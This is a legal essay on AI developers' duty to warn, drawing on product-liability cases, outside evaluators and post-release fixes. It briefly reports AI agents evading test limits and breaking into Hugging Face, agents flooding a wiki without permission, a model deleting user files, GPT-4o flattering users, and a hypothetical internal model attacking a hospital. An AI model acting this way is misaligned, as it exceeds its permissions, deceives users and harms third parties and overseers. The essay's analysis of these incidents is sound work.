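Outside medicine, a company generally doesn't have to warn trained users about dangers that people in their trade should already know. The California Supreme Court applied this sophisticated-user rule in 2008 to a certified air-conditioning technician who had inhaled a toxic gas formed by heated refrigerant. A related rule helps bulk suppliers, because a company that delivers solvent by the tanker has no package to label, and only the buyer knows which workers will handle it.

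In *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can leave the warning to its buyer if it meets two conditions. It must either warn the buyer adequately or know that the buyer is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn downstream users. Whether its reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and how easily the supplier could warn users itself. The case concerned crocidolite, an especially dangerous form of asbestos. Special Electric had brokered sales of it to Johns-Manville, which made it into pipe. William Webb handled the pipe and developed mesothelioma.

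Special Electric lost on both conditions. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no proof that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other types. Nor was there evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse its silence about a new biological capability by pointing out that its customers know AI can be risky.

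Sometimes the danger comes from combining two companies' products. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), manufacturers had sold the U.S. Navy equipment that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. They delivered much of it without asbestos, the Navy added the asbestos later, and two veterans developed cancer. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the manufacturers had a duty to warn if their product required the part, they had reason to know that the combination was likely to be dangerous, and they had no reason to think users would realize this. A manufacturer did not have this duty merely because it could foresee someone adding a dangerous part. The dissenters would have left the warning to the companies that made the asbestos.

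*DeVries* applies only to maritime cases, but its reasoning carries over to AI fairly easily. A hospital-scheduling agent that cannot run without a frontier model is like the Navy's equipment, so the business that sells the agent should warn about the dangers the model adds. A frontier developer whose own agent needs a web browser and permission to run code should likewise warn about the dangers they add. The developer has a better excuse for not warning if a stranger connects its model to laboratory equipment that the model never needed.

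### Businesses and professionals

A business that builds on a model is the obvious candidate for Johns-Manville's role. It knows its customers, and it can add warnings, block some requests or drop a feature. But it knows little about the model's training or testing beyond what the developer tells it, and it has a commercial reason to play down the risks. For an ordinary danger, such as a tutoring app that gives children unsuitable advice, a developer could often rely on a well-informed business to warn parents. In Scenario A, the business can help only if the attacker uses its app, and if it bans him, he can use the model elsewhere.

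A professional who uses a model most resembles the prescribing doctor. A radiologist who reads a scan with a model's help knows the patient, owes the patient a duty of care and can overrule the model. But she is poorly placed to know the model's dangers. The sophisticated-user rule depends on a trade having had time to learn the dangers, and developers replace their models every few months. She needs the developer to tell her how often the current model misses the kind of tumor she is looking for.

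In Scenario A, the professional may be the attacker. A trained virologist who wants to make a weapon is an extremely sophisticated user. He already understands the danger, and he will not pass the developer's warning on to his victims.

### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators can know a model much better than any customer does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see the evidence and share their conclusions with the public. This is close to the reasoning behind the learned-intermediary rule, with METR in the doctor's role.

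The timing of access matters as well as its depth. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first got around the limits of a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for cases like Scenario C, where the company may never release the model.

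OpenAI announced its own program with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot but judged that it fell short of that promise.

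Developers' control over staff and access threatens the evaluators' independence more than money does. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs, approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for further access.

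In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. That standard is fair, but METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

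Limits on what evaluators may publish are a bigger problem. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

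The terms for an assessment that METR published three weeks later were broader. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Cuts aren't always this extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved four companies, METR said that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

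A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the uncut assessment, and the company refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter on the company's behalf, White (2026) accepted that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the same title and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. With prescription drugs, by comparison, a regulator has seen the clinical data even though patients usually haven't.

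OpenAI's terms would keep Transluce from warning the public in Scenario C, because they bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may well act on them, but a hospital whose computers such a model might attack would get no warning from Transluce.

Evaluators such as METR also cannot delay a release or shut a model down, whereas a doctor can decline to write a prescription. Сизов reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, but no such agency backs METR. A developer that briefs evaluators and listens to them has some evidence that it took reasonable care. But section 6(d) requires it to warn someone "in a position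 to reduce the risks", and briefing evaluators does not meet that requirement unless they are free to alert such people.

### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on AI companies for its budget, and it can consult intelligence agencies and call the people who run hospitals and power grids. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known example. In a written answer of December 3 (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), the government said the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment.

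It tests them because companies let it. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. A letter that month from the chair of the Commons science committee, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident. An institute that a company can turn away is in a weaker position than a doctor, whom the patient cannot lawfully bypass. (A regulator that can demand reports and block a release would be another matter.)

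The institute could still pass on warnings. In Scenario B, a developer might reasonably tell it which control systems a model can break into and rely on it to alert the companies that use them, if there is a firm arrangement for it to do so. Without one, the developer would be in Wyeth's position in *Reyes*, having informed a public body that told nobody else.

### Is the public like the patients at a vaccination clinic?

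Mass vaccination looks like the closest medical analogy for a model released to hundreds of millions of people. In both cases, anyone can get the product, nobody assesses each person at risk, and a danger that is tiny for any individual can add up to serious harm across the population. If the analogy holds, a developer can't satisfy its duty just by informing someone knowledgeable.

The analogy fails in one important respect, because a warning at the clinic would have let Davis choose whether to take the vaccine. Giving people a choice is the second of the two purposes a warning can have. The public in Scenario A has no such choice, since an epidemic reaches people whether or not they approve of the model that helped start it.

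A closer match is someone who catches polio from another person's vaccine. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that a vaccinated baby can pass to the family. In *Johnson v. American Cyanamid* (1986), the Kansas Supreme Court reversed a $10 million jury verdict for a father who had caught polio this way, holding that the manufacturer had adequately warned the doctor. The ruling was defensible, because the doctor knew which family was at risk and could tell the parents to take care or get vaccinated themselves. In Scenario A, nobody plays the doctor's role for the public as a whole, though a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order.

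An expert can therefore stand in for the public when the warning is meant to prevent harm and the expert can prevent it. An expert can less easily stand in when the warning is meant to let people choose whether to take the risk. That would require someone with the authority to choose for them and the power to refuse, and neither METR nor the British institute has both.

After lawsuits had driven makers of childhood vaccines out of the market, Congress passed a 1986 act that protects manufacturers from suits based solely on their failure to warn the patient directly. In return, health-care providers must hand out standard information written by the government, and a tax on each dose compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove fault. A federal agency must also license a vaccine before anyone can sell it. A frontier AI developer has a good argument for the same protection only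 if it accepts similar conditions.

The compensation fund would be the hardest part to copy. If a vaccine injures one person in a million, 100 million doses will produce about 100 claims, which a small tax can cover year after year. A fund for a rare AI-assisted epidemic would probably receive no claims for centuries and then perhaps a million at once.

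## Does the duty continue after a model is released?

Companies often learn how dangerous a product is only after people have started using it. Courts in many American states then impose a post-sale duty to warn of dangers that a company discovers after selling a product. A company can have this duty even if it took all reasonable care before the sale.

### Comstock v. General Motors

On January 17, 1954, the power brakes on Leon Friend's 1953 Buick stopped working. The next morning he drove it to the dealer using the emergency brake. A few minutes after he arrived, the assistant service manager went to move the car, forgot that the brakes had failed, and crushed the leg of a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who later lost the leg.

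Buick, a division of General Motors, already knew about the fault. A seal in the brake cylinder hardened and let the fluid escape, and the dealer had seen brakes fail within weeks of the model's launch in the fall of 1952. In the last three months of 1953, Buick gave its dealers nearly 8,000 repair kits and told them to fix, at Buick's expense, any affected car that came into the shop. The dealers did so without telling the owners, and the assistant service manager testified that "it was a hush thing."

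In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959), Justice Edwards accepted that a jury might find General Motors had made the brakes with reasonable care. But once the company knew of the fault, it had to use "all reasonable means" to warn the cars' buyers. Buick's general service manager had testified that the company didn't know who all the owners were, but its dealers had sold them the cars. Comstock was a bystander who, like Nathan Williams's brother in the asbestos case, could sue over a warning that someone else should have received.

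### When a seller must warn, and when it must recall

Manufacturers dislike this duty because it has no obvious end. Henderson and Twerski, who led the drafting of the product liability Restatement, called it "timeless" and a "monster duty", according to Law Journal Newsletters (2003). Section 10 of their Restatement limits it by requiring four conditions to hold together:

- the seller knows about a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property, or ought reasonably to know about it;
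- the seller can identify the people who need a warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

John Lewis lost his case on the second condition. In 1988 he lost four fingers to a snow blower that Ariens had made in 1966 and that he had bought second-hand in 1982. Studies had described the danger in 1971 and 1975, before he owned the machine. In *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted section 10 but found that Ariens owed Lewis no warning because it had no reasonable way to identify him. A lower court had suggested that a manufacturer might have to reach later owners through the internet and the press if the danger were urgent enough and threatened enough people.

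Section 11 of the Restatement is much more lenient about recalls. A seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller has chosen to begin one. Even then, the seller is liable only if it carries out the recall unreasonably. The drafters feared that a broader rule would require manufacturers to recall older products whenever they designed a safer one. They also thought regulators were better placed than juries to decide when a recall was worth the cost.

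Some states reject even the duty to warn after a sale. The Massachusetts judges cited a 1998 federal ruling that Nebraska would not recognize such a duty. Michigan's supreme court has read *Comstock* narrowly, and held in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995) that manufacturers have no continuing duty to repair or recall their products.

Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), a law firm's commentary, summarizes the main disagreement. Supporters of the duty argue that manufacturers are the first to hear about new problems and can best pass the news on. Opponents reply that manufacturers often can't find the owners of a product that has changed hands several times. How much this practical objection applies to AI depends on how the developer released the model.

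### A model on the company's own computers

Developers host most frontier models themselves. Users send questions over the internet and never receive a copy of the model, so they cannot pass it on to someone else as they could a snow blower.

Such a developer can usually meet all four conditions. It can monitor how people use the model and investigate when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. The developer has contact details for most of its account holders and can show a message to anyone who opens the app, so it can send a warning at almost no cost.

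The developer can also change the model for everyone at once, or switch it off. Ramakrishnan points out that this control extends to versions that other businesses have customized through the developer's service. Switching off a dangerous ability would protect people who have never heard of the model, which a message to users could not do in Scenario A. But it would not take back instructions an attacker had already received.

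A developer that hosts its model may be liable even without a special post-sale rule, because it supplies the model again every day. If it discovers a fault on Monday and leaves the service running, it knows of the danger when it serves a new customer on Tuesday. The ordinary duty to warn covers that customer, even in a state that rejects post-sale duties. Section 10 matters mainly for people who used the model before Monday and may still be harmed.

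### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before launch, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small trial group liked it, so the company released the update.

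The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. General Motors, by contrast, had needed tens of thousands of repair kits and the cooperation of every dealer to fix its brakes.

OpenAI took longer to tell people about the risks than to fix the model. It had not announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes. On Sunday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", which does not read like a safety warning. The company published a short notice about the rollback on April 29. In a fuller account on May 2, it said that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance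 and risky behavior. By then the faulty version was no longer available in ChatGPT. Both company notices were public posts, and neither describes individual messages to people who had used that version.

It isn't clear that section 10 required such messages. A few days of flattery would harm very few users, and OpenAI may not have known which ones. But it could have shown every user a one-sentence message in the app on Sunday night at almost no cost, and someone the model had just encouraged to stop taking a medicine would have had good reason to read it. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

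The rollback also removed only the fault OpenAI had noticed. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update, and his parents blame his conversations with earlier versions of the same model for his death.

### Weights that anyone can download

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down its own download page, but it can't delete or control the copies other people have made. People can store these copies offline, share them, combine them with other software and train out the safeguards. Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversible for this reason.

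The developer may still learn of new dangers after release, because people often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Open weights let outsiders do some of this research. Since companies are legally expected to keep up with research on their products, the first condition of section 10 is often easy to meet.

The second and third conditions are much harder to meet. The developer can easily find some recipients, such as cloud companies that offer the model to their own customers, and should warn them. But it usually has no reliable list of everyone else who holds a copy. Those people resemble Lewis, who bought his snow blower from the sister of a friend. A notice on the download page would help well-meaning users who happened to return, and posting one takes so little effort that a developer has no good excuse for leaving it out.

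Warnings are least effective against the people most likely to use a model to cause harm. Suppose that 100,000 people have downloaded a model, and 99% of them delete it after hearing that it can help make a biological weapon. That leaves 1,000 copies, and anyone who wanted a weapon would be unusually likely to have kept one. Section 10 wouldn't require a warning to such a person anyway, because he already knows about the risk.

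But the people who need a warning may not have copies of the model. The commentary to section 10, which the Massachusetts judges quoted in Lewis's case, says that recipients need not be the original purchasers if they can reduce the risk effectively. DNA suppliers fit this description, so a developer could usefully warn them about a published model even if it didn't know who held the weights.

Apart from such cases, a developer has to take most of its precautions before it publishes the weights, because it can't count on correcting serious faults later. A court should therefore expect more testing from it than from a company that hosts the same model.

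### Models used only inside the company

Sections 10 and 11 apply to sellers and distributors, so they don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. The general duty of someone who creates a risk does cover such a model, and under section 39 of the other Restatement, that duty continues after the conduct that created the risk ends. Section 10's conditions are still a useful guide to what reasonable care would involve.

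The company has a particular outsider to warn only once the model has broken into someone's computers, as with the hospital in Scenario C. The company can then also shut the model down, if it is watching the logs and the model has not copied itself elsewhere.

Hugging Face reported an intrusion in mid-July 2026, before OpenAI said on July 21 that its own unreleased models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Under section 10, the most important facts are when OpenAI knew and when it told Hugging Face, because a private call would have been enough to let Hugging Face protect itself.

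A second episode became public only because outsiders investigated it. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. On September 16, OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing them and reported six more, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

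Filling a dormant wiki with text probably doesn't pose the "substantial risk of harm" that section 10 requires, so OpenAI may have had no duty in tort to tell anyone about it. Still, agents that write to outside websites without permission might next write to one that matters. The episode could therefore count as evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, of a more serious danger. (Deadlines for reporting incidents to a government are a separate matter.)

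### Does the power to fix a model create a duty to fix it?

The duty should often continue after release when the developer hosts the model. Section 11 protects manufacturers from the cost of finding and collecting old products, but the developer of a hosted model has none to collect. The developer also still supplies the model, so the rules on what a company may sell continue to apply. According to the Restatement's commentary on defective design, a warning is not enough if it would leave a significant part of the danger in place and the seller could reasonably have designed that danger out.

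In July 2026, users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, and in some cases entire databases, without permission. OpenAI had already warned about such risks, according to an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The warnings would be a weak defense if a small change, such as requiring the user's approval before any deletion, would have prevented most of the losses.

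European law comes closer to an explicit duty. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a product that was safe when it reached the market but later became defective because it lacked a safety update within the manufacturer's control. The directive doesn't directly require companies to provide updates. It makes an exception where the manufacturer offered an update and the owner didn't install it, which would help a developer that had published corrected weights.

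There are two good arguments against a strict duty to fix. Hasty fixes can cause new harm, and the GPT-4o update was itself a set of intended improvements. Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who rely on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and, after an outcry, restored it for paying users within days. These arguments support allowing a developer reasonable time to test a fix or prepare a withdrawal, but they don't justify withholding a warning in the meantime, when users could still protect themselves.

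A company that can fix a fault remotely may be tempted to do so without telling its customers, much as Buick's dealers replaced the seals. American car law no longer allows this for safety defects. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over a weakness in its driver-assistance system, it fixed them with a remote software update but still had to notify the owners. AI users may need such a notice more than drivers do. Repairing a car's brakes makes its driver safe, but correcting a faulty model does not fix the software it wrote for a company last month.

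## Would a warning have changed the outcome?

A company that fails to give a required warning owes damages only if the plaintiff shows that the warning would have prevented the harm. The warning would have made no difference if the people who needed it already knew about the danger or would have ignored the message.

### Dangers that people already know about

*Warning! Failure to Read this Article May Be Hazardous to Your Failure* (Bowbeer, Lumish and Cohen, 2000) describes the case of a man in Massachusetts who fell from the seventh step of an eight-foot ladder and sued the manufacturer for failing to warn him. He lost in 1998, after testifying that the ladder shook every time he used it and that he didn't need anyone to tell him not to climb so high.

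Under comment j to section 2 of the product liability Restatement, a seller is generally not liable for failing to warn of risks that are obvious or commonly known to foreseeable users. Warning of such risks rarely makes anyone safer, and it can make people pay less attention to warnings about dangers they don't know. If reasonable people could disagree about whether a danger was obvious, the jury decides.

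Tobacco companies argued in court for decades that the dangers of smoking were common knowledge, though they had spent years publicly disputing that smoking caused disease. In *Roysdon v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court ruled against a Tennessee smoker who had lost part of a leg to vascular disease, partly because it agreed that the dangers were widely known.

The Texas Supreme Court drew a finer distinction in *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997). Wiley Grinnell began smoking in 1952, at 19, and developed lung cancer. The court held that people in 1952 generally knew smoking was bad for them, so the company had no duty to warn about that. But the company had not shown that people also knew cigarettes were addictive, so Grinnell's family could sue over the failure to warn about addiction. A 19-year-old who thinks he can quit whenever he likes may accept a health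 risk he would otherwise refuse.

A frontier developer could try the same defense. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and news outlets around the world covered it. The companies could argue that nobody since then has needed to be told that AI might be catastrophic, and this argument would fit their past public statements better than it fit those of the tobacco companies.

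The defense should work against a claim that a developer should have warned the public about AI in general, but it should fail for most warnings that would have been useful. Under Comment j, the defense depends on what "the prospective addressee" of the warning knows. A DNA supplier that has heard that AI might cause extinction still doesn't know that a model released last week can help an amateur disguise an order so that it passes the supplier's screening. That gap is at least as large as the one between knowing that smoking is unhealthy and knowing that it is addictive.

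The question is harder when the developer has already published the specific danger. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, a medical device case, Groban (2024) wrote that a manufacturer need not warn doctors about risks the medical profession already knows. A developer can fairly say that DNA suppliers knew about a finding in a system card if they have read and discussed it, but not if it is on page 140 of a document that nobody in their business opens.

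Even if the developer wins on this point, the victims could still argue that the model needed better safeguards. Under a New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource, a supplier has no duty to warn of an obvious risk, but it may still have to design the risk out if it should expect users to leave themselves or others unprotected.

### Proving that someone would have listened

*Fixing Failure to Warn* (Twerski and Henderson, 2015) points out that a warning prevents harm only if the person who controls the risk cooperates, just as a seat belt, unlike an air bag, protects only a driver who buckles it. A plaintiff therefore has to prove how someone would have responded to a warning that was never given. *Resolving the Dilemma of Nonjusticiable Causation in Failure-to-Warn Litigation* (Twerski and Cohen, 2010) argues from social science research that this is impossible in all but extreme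 cases.

Some courts help plaintiffs by assuming that people would have read and followed an adequate warning, unless the company produces evidence that they wouldn't have. The company might show, for example, that the plaintiff had ignored a similar warning on another machine. The Texas Supreme Court was the first to adopt this "heeding presumption," in 1972. Courts in Indiana, New Jersey, Ohio and Oklahoma have also adopted it, while Montana's and Nevada's supreme courts have refused. A federal judge found in 2007 that no California court had accepted the presumption.

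In 1993, New Jersey's supreme court defended the presumption that people would have heeded a warning as a way to encourage companies to warn, but admitted that it did not accurately describe how people behave. Montana's court rejected the presumption the same year as too doubtful. New Jersey's argument is better when the company gave no warning at all, because the company's silence is why nobody can know what a warning would have done. That argument supports making the company bear the uncertainty, but it gives a jury no reason to believe that a warning would have worked.

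Twerski and Henderson object more to vague claims than to the presumption. One of their examples is *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), in which teenagers in Maryland decided to scent a candle. One of them poured cologne on it just below the flame, and the fire burned her 17-year-old friend's neck and breast. The state's highest court sided with the injured girl without requiring anyone to specify the label's wording or print size, or to explain why a teenager would have read it before picking up the bottle.

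Twerski and Henderson would make every plaintiff propose a "reasonable alternative warning", stating exactly what the company should have communicated, how and to whom. The presumption would then apply to that warning. This is a demanding rule for an injured teenager, but it would be useful in AI cases. In Scenario A, the victim's lawyers would have to draft the warning about biological misuse that the developer should have given and name its recipients. They would soon see that a warning to the general public would not have saved her.

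### Himes v. Somatics

It is harder to prove that a warning would have changed the outcome when the warning has to pass through an expert. Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help her. Her doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She says the treatment caused permanent brain damage and memory loss, and that Somatics, which made the device, had not warned Fidaleo of those risks.

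Fidaleo testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. The federal trial court thought this ended the case, because a stronger warning would not have changed his decision. The appeals court asked California's supreme court whether that was the right test under state law.

Groban, writing for a unanimous court, held that a patient can win even if her doctor would still have recommended the treatment after a stronger warning, because the patient makes the final decision. In that case she must prove that her doctor would have passed the warning on to her and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite the recommendation. The jury should consider how ill she was, what else she had tried and how well established the treatment was. Groban conceded that a prudent person would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that her doctor thought necessary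 to save her life.

Himes wanted the court to rely on what she would have done. Groban rejected this because a patient who has already suffered the injury will naturally believe she would have refused. He limited the objective test to drugs and medical devices, so it would not automatically apply to an AI model. In August 2024 the federal appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to apply the new test, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy.

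The company also argued that Fidaleo had never read any of the material it sent him. Groban left open whether that would defeat the claim. The same problem would arise in many AI cases, because a warning to a utility or a DNA supplier has no effect if nobody reads it.

The reasoning in *Himes* helps people harmed by AI only when they had a decision to make. A patient whose radiologist uses an AI model could argue that if the developer had disclosed the model's error rate, the radiologist would have told her and she would have asked for a second opinion. Someone who catches an engineered virus had no treatment to refuse, so her case depends entirely on what the experts would have done.

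### How much do warnings change behavior?

*The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis, pooled 243 results from 66 articles and expressed them as correlations, where 0 means a label made no difference. Labels urging people to cut down on something or stop had a correlation of 0.32 with attention but only 0.18 with behavior. Labels on how to use a product safely had a correlation of 0.39 with behavior.

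A correlation of 0.18 roughly corresponds to a label raising the share of people who act safely from 41% to 59%, and a correlation of 0.39 to a rise from about 30% to 70%. People seem much more willing to put on goggles than to give something up.

Warnings may have smaller effects in the real world than in studies. *Don't look here*, an article from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), notes that much of the research relies on what people say about warnings, often in a laboratory. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 randomized trials of labels on food and alcohol and found that people were 26% less likely to choose a labeled product. But some of the choices were hypothetical, and only one trial had consumption as a main outcome.

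The best evidence on the effect of warning experts comes from medicine. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* examined advisories in four countries between 2009 and 2015. After 20 advisories that did not concern dosage, use of the drugs fell by an average of 5.8%, with a confidence interval from under 1% to about 11%. After four advisories about dosage, there was no clear change.

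Two American studies of boxed warnings, the most prominent kind the Food and Drug Administration requires, reached different results. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* found that use of the drug declined after a warning about psychiatric side effects, although nobody had established that the drug caused them. *Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings* used nearly five million yearly prescriber records to compare antibiotics that had received warnings with another group, and found that the warnings made no detectable difference to prescribing.

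A doctor who keeps prescribing a drug after a warning may have taken the warning into account, either by watching her patients more closely or by deciding that the benefit is worth the risk. Still, official warnings often change what doctors prescribe only slightly, even though doctors are trained professionals with a legal duty to their patients. A jury should not assume that a busy DNA supplier would have done better.

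### Too many warnings

Henderson and Twerski argued in *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability* (1990) that warning about remote risks makes warnings about likelier risks less effective. They were criticizing courts, which often treat a warning as nearly free because it needs only a little ink. In a passage that Bowbeer and colleagues quote, they predicted that many consumers would "give up on warnings altogether". They thought the few who still took warnings seriously would probably overreact and spend too much on safety.

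Henderson and Twerski admitted that nobody can say exactly where warning overload begins, which is why companies rarely persuade a jury that one more warning would have been too many. Rheingold and Feinglass (1997), in *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context*, use the same difficulty to defend the traditional duty. They would leave the question to juries because the harm of overload is hard to measure and a warning costs little.

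Henderson and Twerski are right about the mechanism, and Rheingold and Feinglass have a fair point about proof. For AI, the answer depends largely on who gets the warning. Most people who use chatbots every day have presumably stopped noticing the disclaimer that the model can make mistakes, and adding a line about pathogens would protect nobody. But a developer that withheld a single private alert from a few dozen DNA suppliers for fear of overloading them would have a weak excuse.

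Experts can also get too many alerts. A supplier could easily receive several hundred a year if ten developers each sent it a notice about every update. Some volunteer maintainers of open-source software asked Anthropic to slow down during Project Glasswing, although the flaws it reported were real. A developer should therefore save its alerts for findings that ought to change what the recipient does. Specific wording probably helps too. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis in which warnings about particular health harms generally worked better than warnings about addiction, though the analysis measured interest and intentions more than behavior.

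### Who could have prevented the harm?

Causation is easiest to prove in Scenario C, where a company's internal model breaks into a hospital's computers. Suppose the developer sees the intrusion in its logs at 2 a.m., tells nobody, and the hospital's machines fail at 6 a.m. The plaintiffs need to show only that someone at the hospital would have answered the phone and disconnected the machines in time. If the developer discovered the intrusion at 7 a.m., a warning would have come too late to prevent the failure, and the plaintiffs would have to argue that the developer was careless in how it ran or monitored the model.

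In Scenario B, the attack on a power grid, the useful warning is technical advice to the utility, which is closer to a safe-use label than to a plea to stop smoking. The utility's records would show how it had handled earlier alerts. If it usually fixed serious flaws within a month and the attack came three months after the developer should have warned it, the plaintiffs would have a good case. If repairs usually took a year, the plaintiffs would need to show that the utility would have disconnected the equipment in the meantime.

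Scenario A is much harder for the plaintiffs. The attacker would not follow a warning, so it would be absurd to presume that he would. His victims could not have avoided a virus they didn't know was coming. The plaintiffs would have to argue that someone between the attacker and the victims, such as a DNA supplier, would have heeded a warning. Ohio's supreme court applied the heeding presumption in a case about warnings to doctors, so another court might extend it to suppliers.

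Even then, several things must go right for the warning to prevent the attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance the supplier would have acted on the warning, a 70% chance that tighter screening would have caught the attacker's order, and a 70% chance that he would not then have found another source. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only 39%. If the court presumes that the supplier would have acted, the chance rises to 49%, which is still too low to prove that the warning would probably have prevented the attack.

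This all-or-nothing rule is especially harsh in a catastrophe. If 39% of a drug's users would have refused it after a better warning, some of them can probably prove it. But in Scenario A, the same DNA order killed everyone, so a 39% chance that a warning would have saved them means that all the victims lose. Some states let a patient recover partial damages when a doctor's mistake took away a chance of survival, even one below half. Courts have mostly confined that approach to medical malpractice, but a mass disaster is a good reason to reconsider that limit.

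### When someone else commits the crime

In 1910 a Kentucky court heard a case against a railroad whose tank car had derailed and spilled gasoline. A man struck a match nearby, and the explosion injured a resident named Watson. The court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had set the fire on purpose. Many courts once held that a deliberate crime cuts off the liability of anyone who had made it easier.

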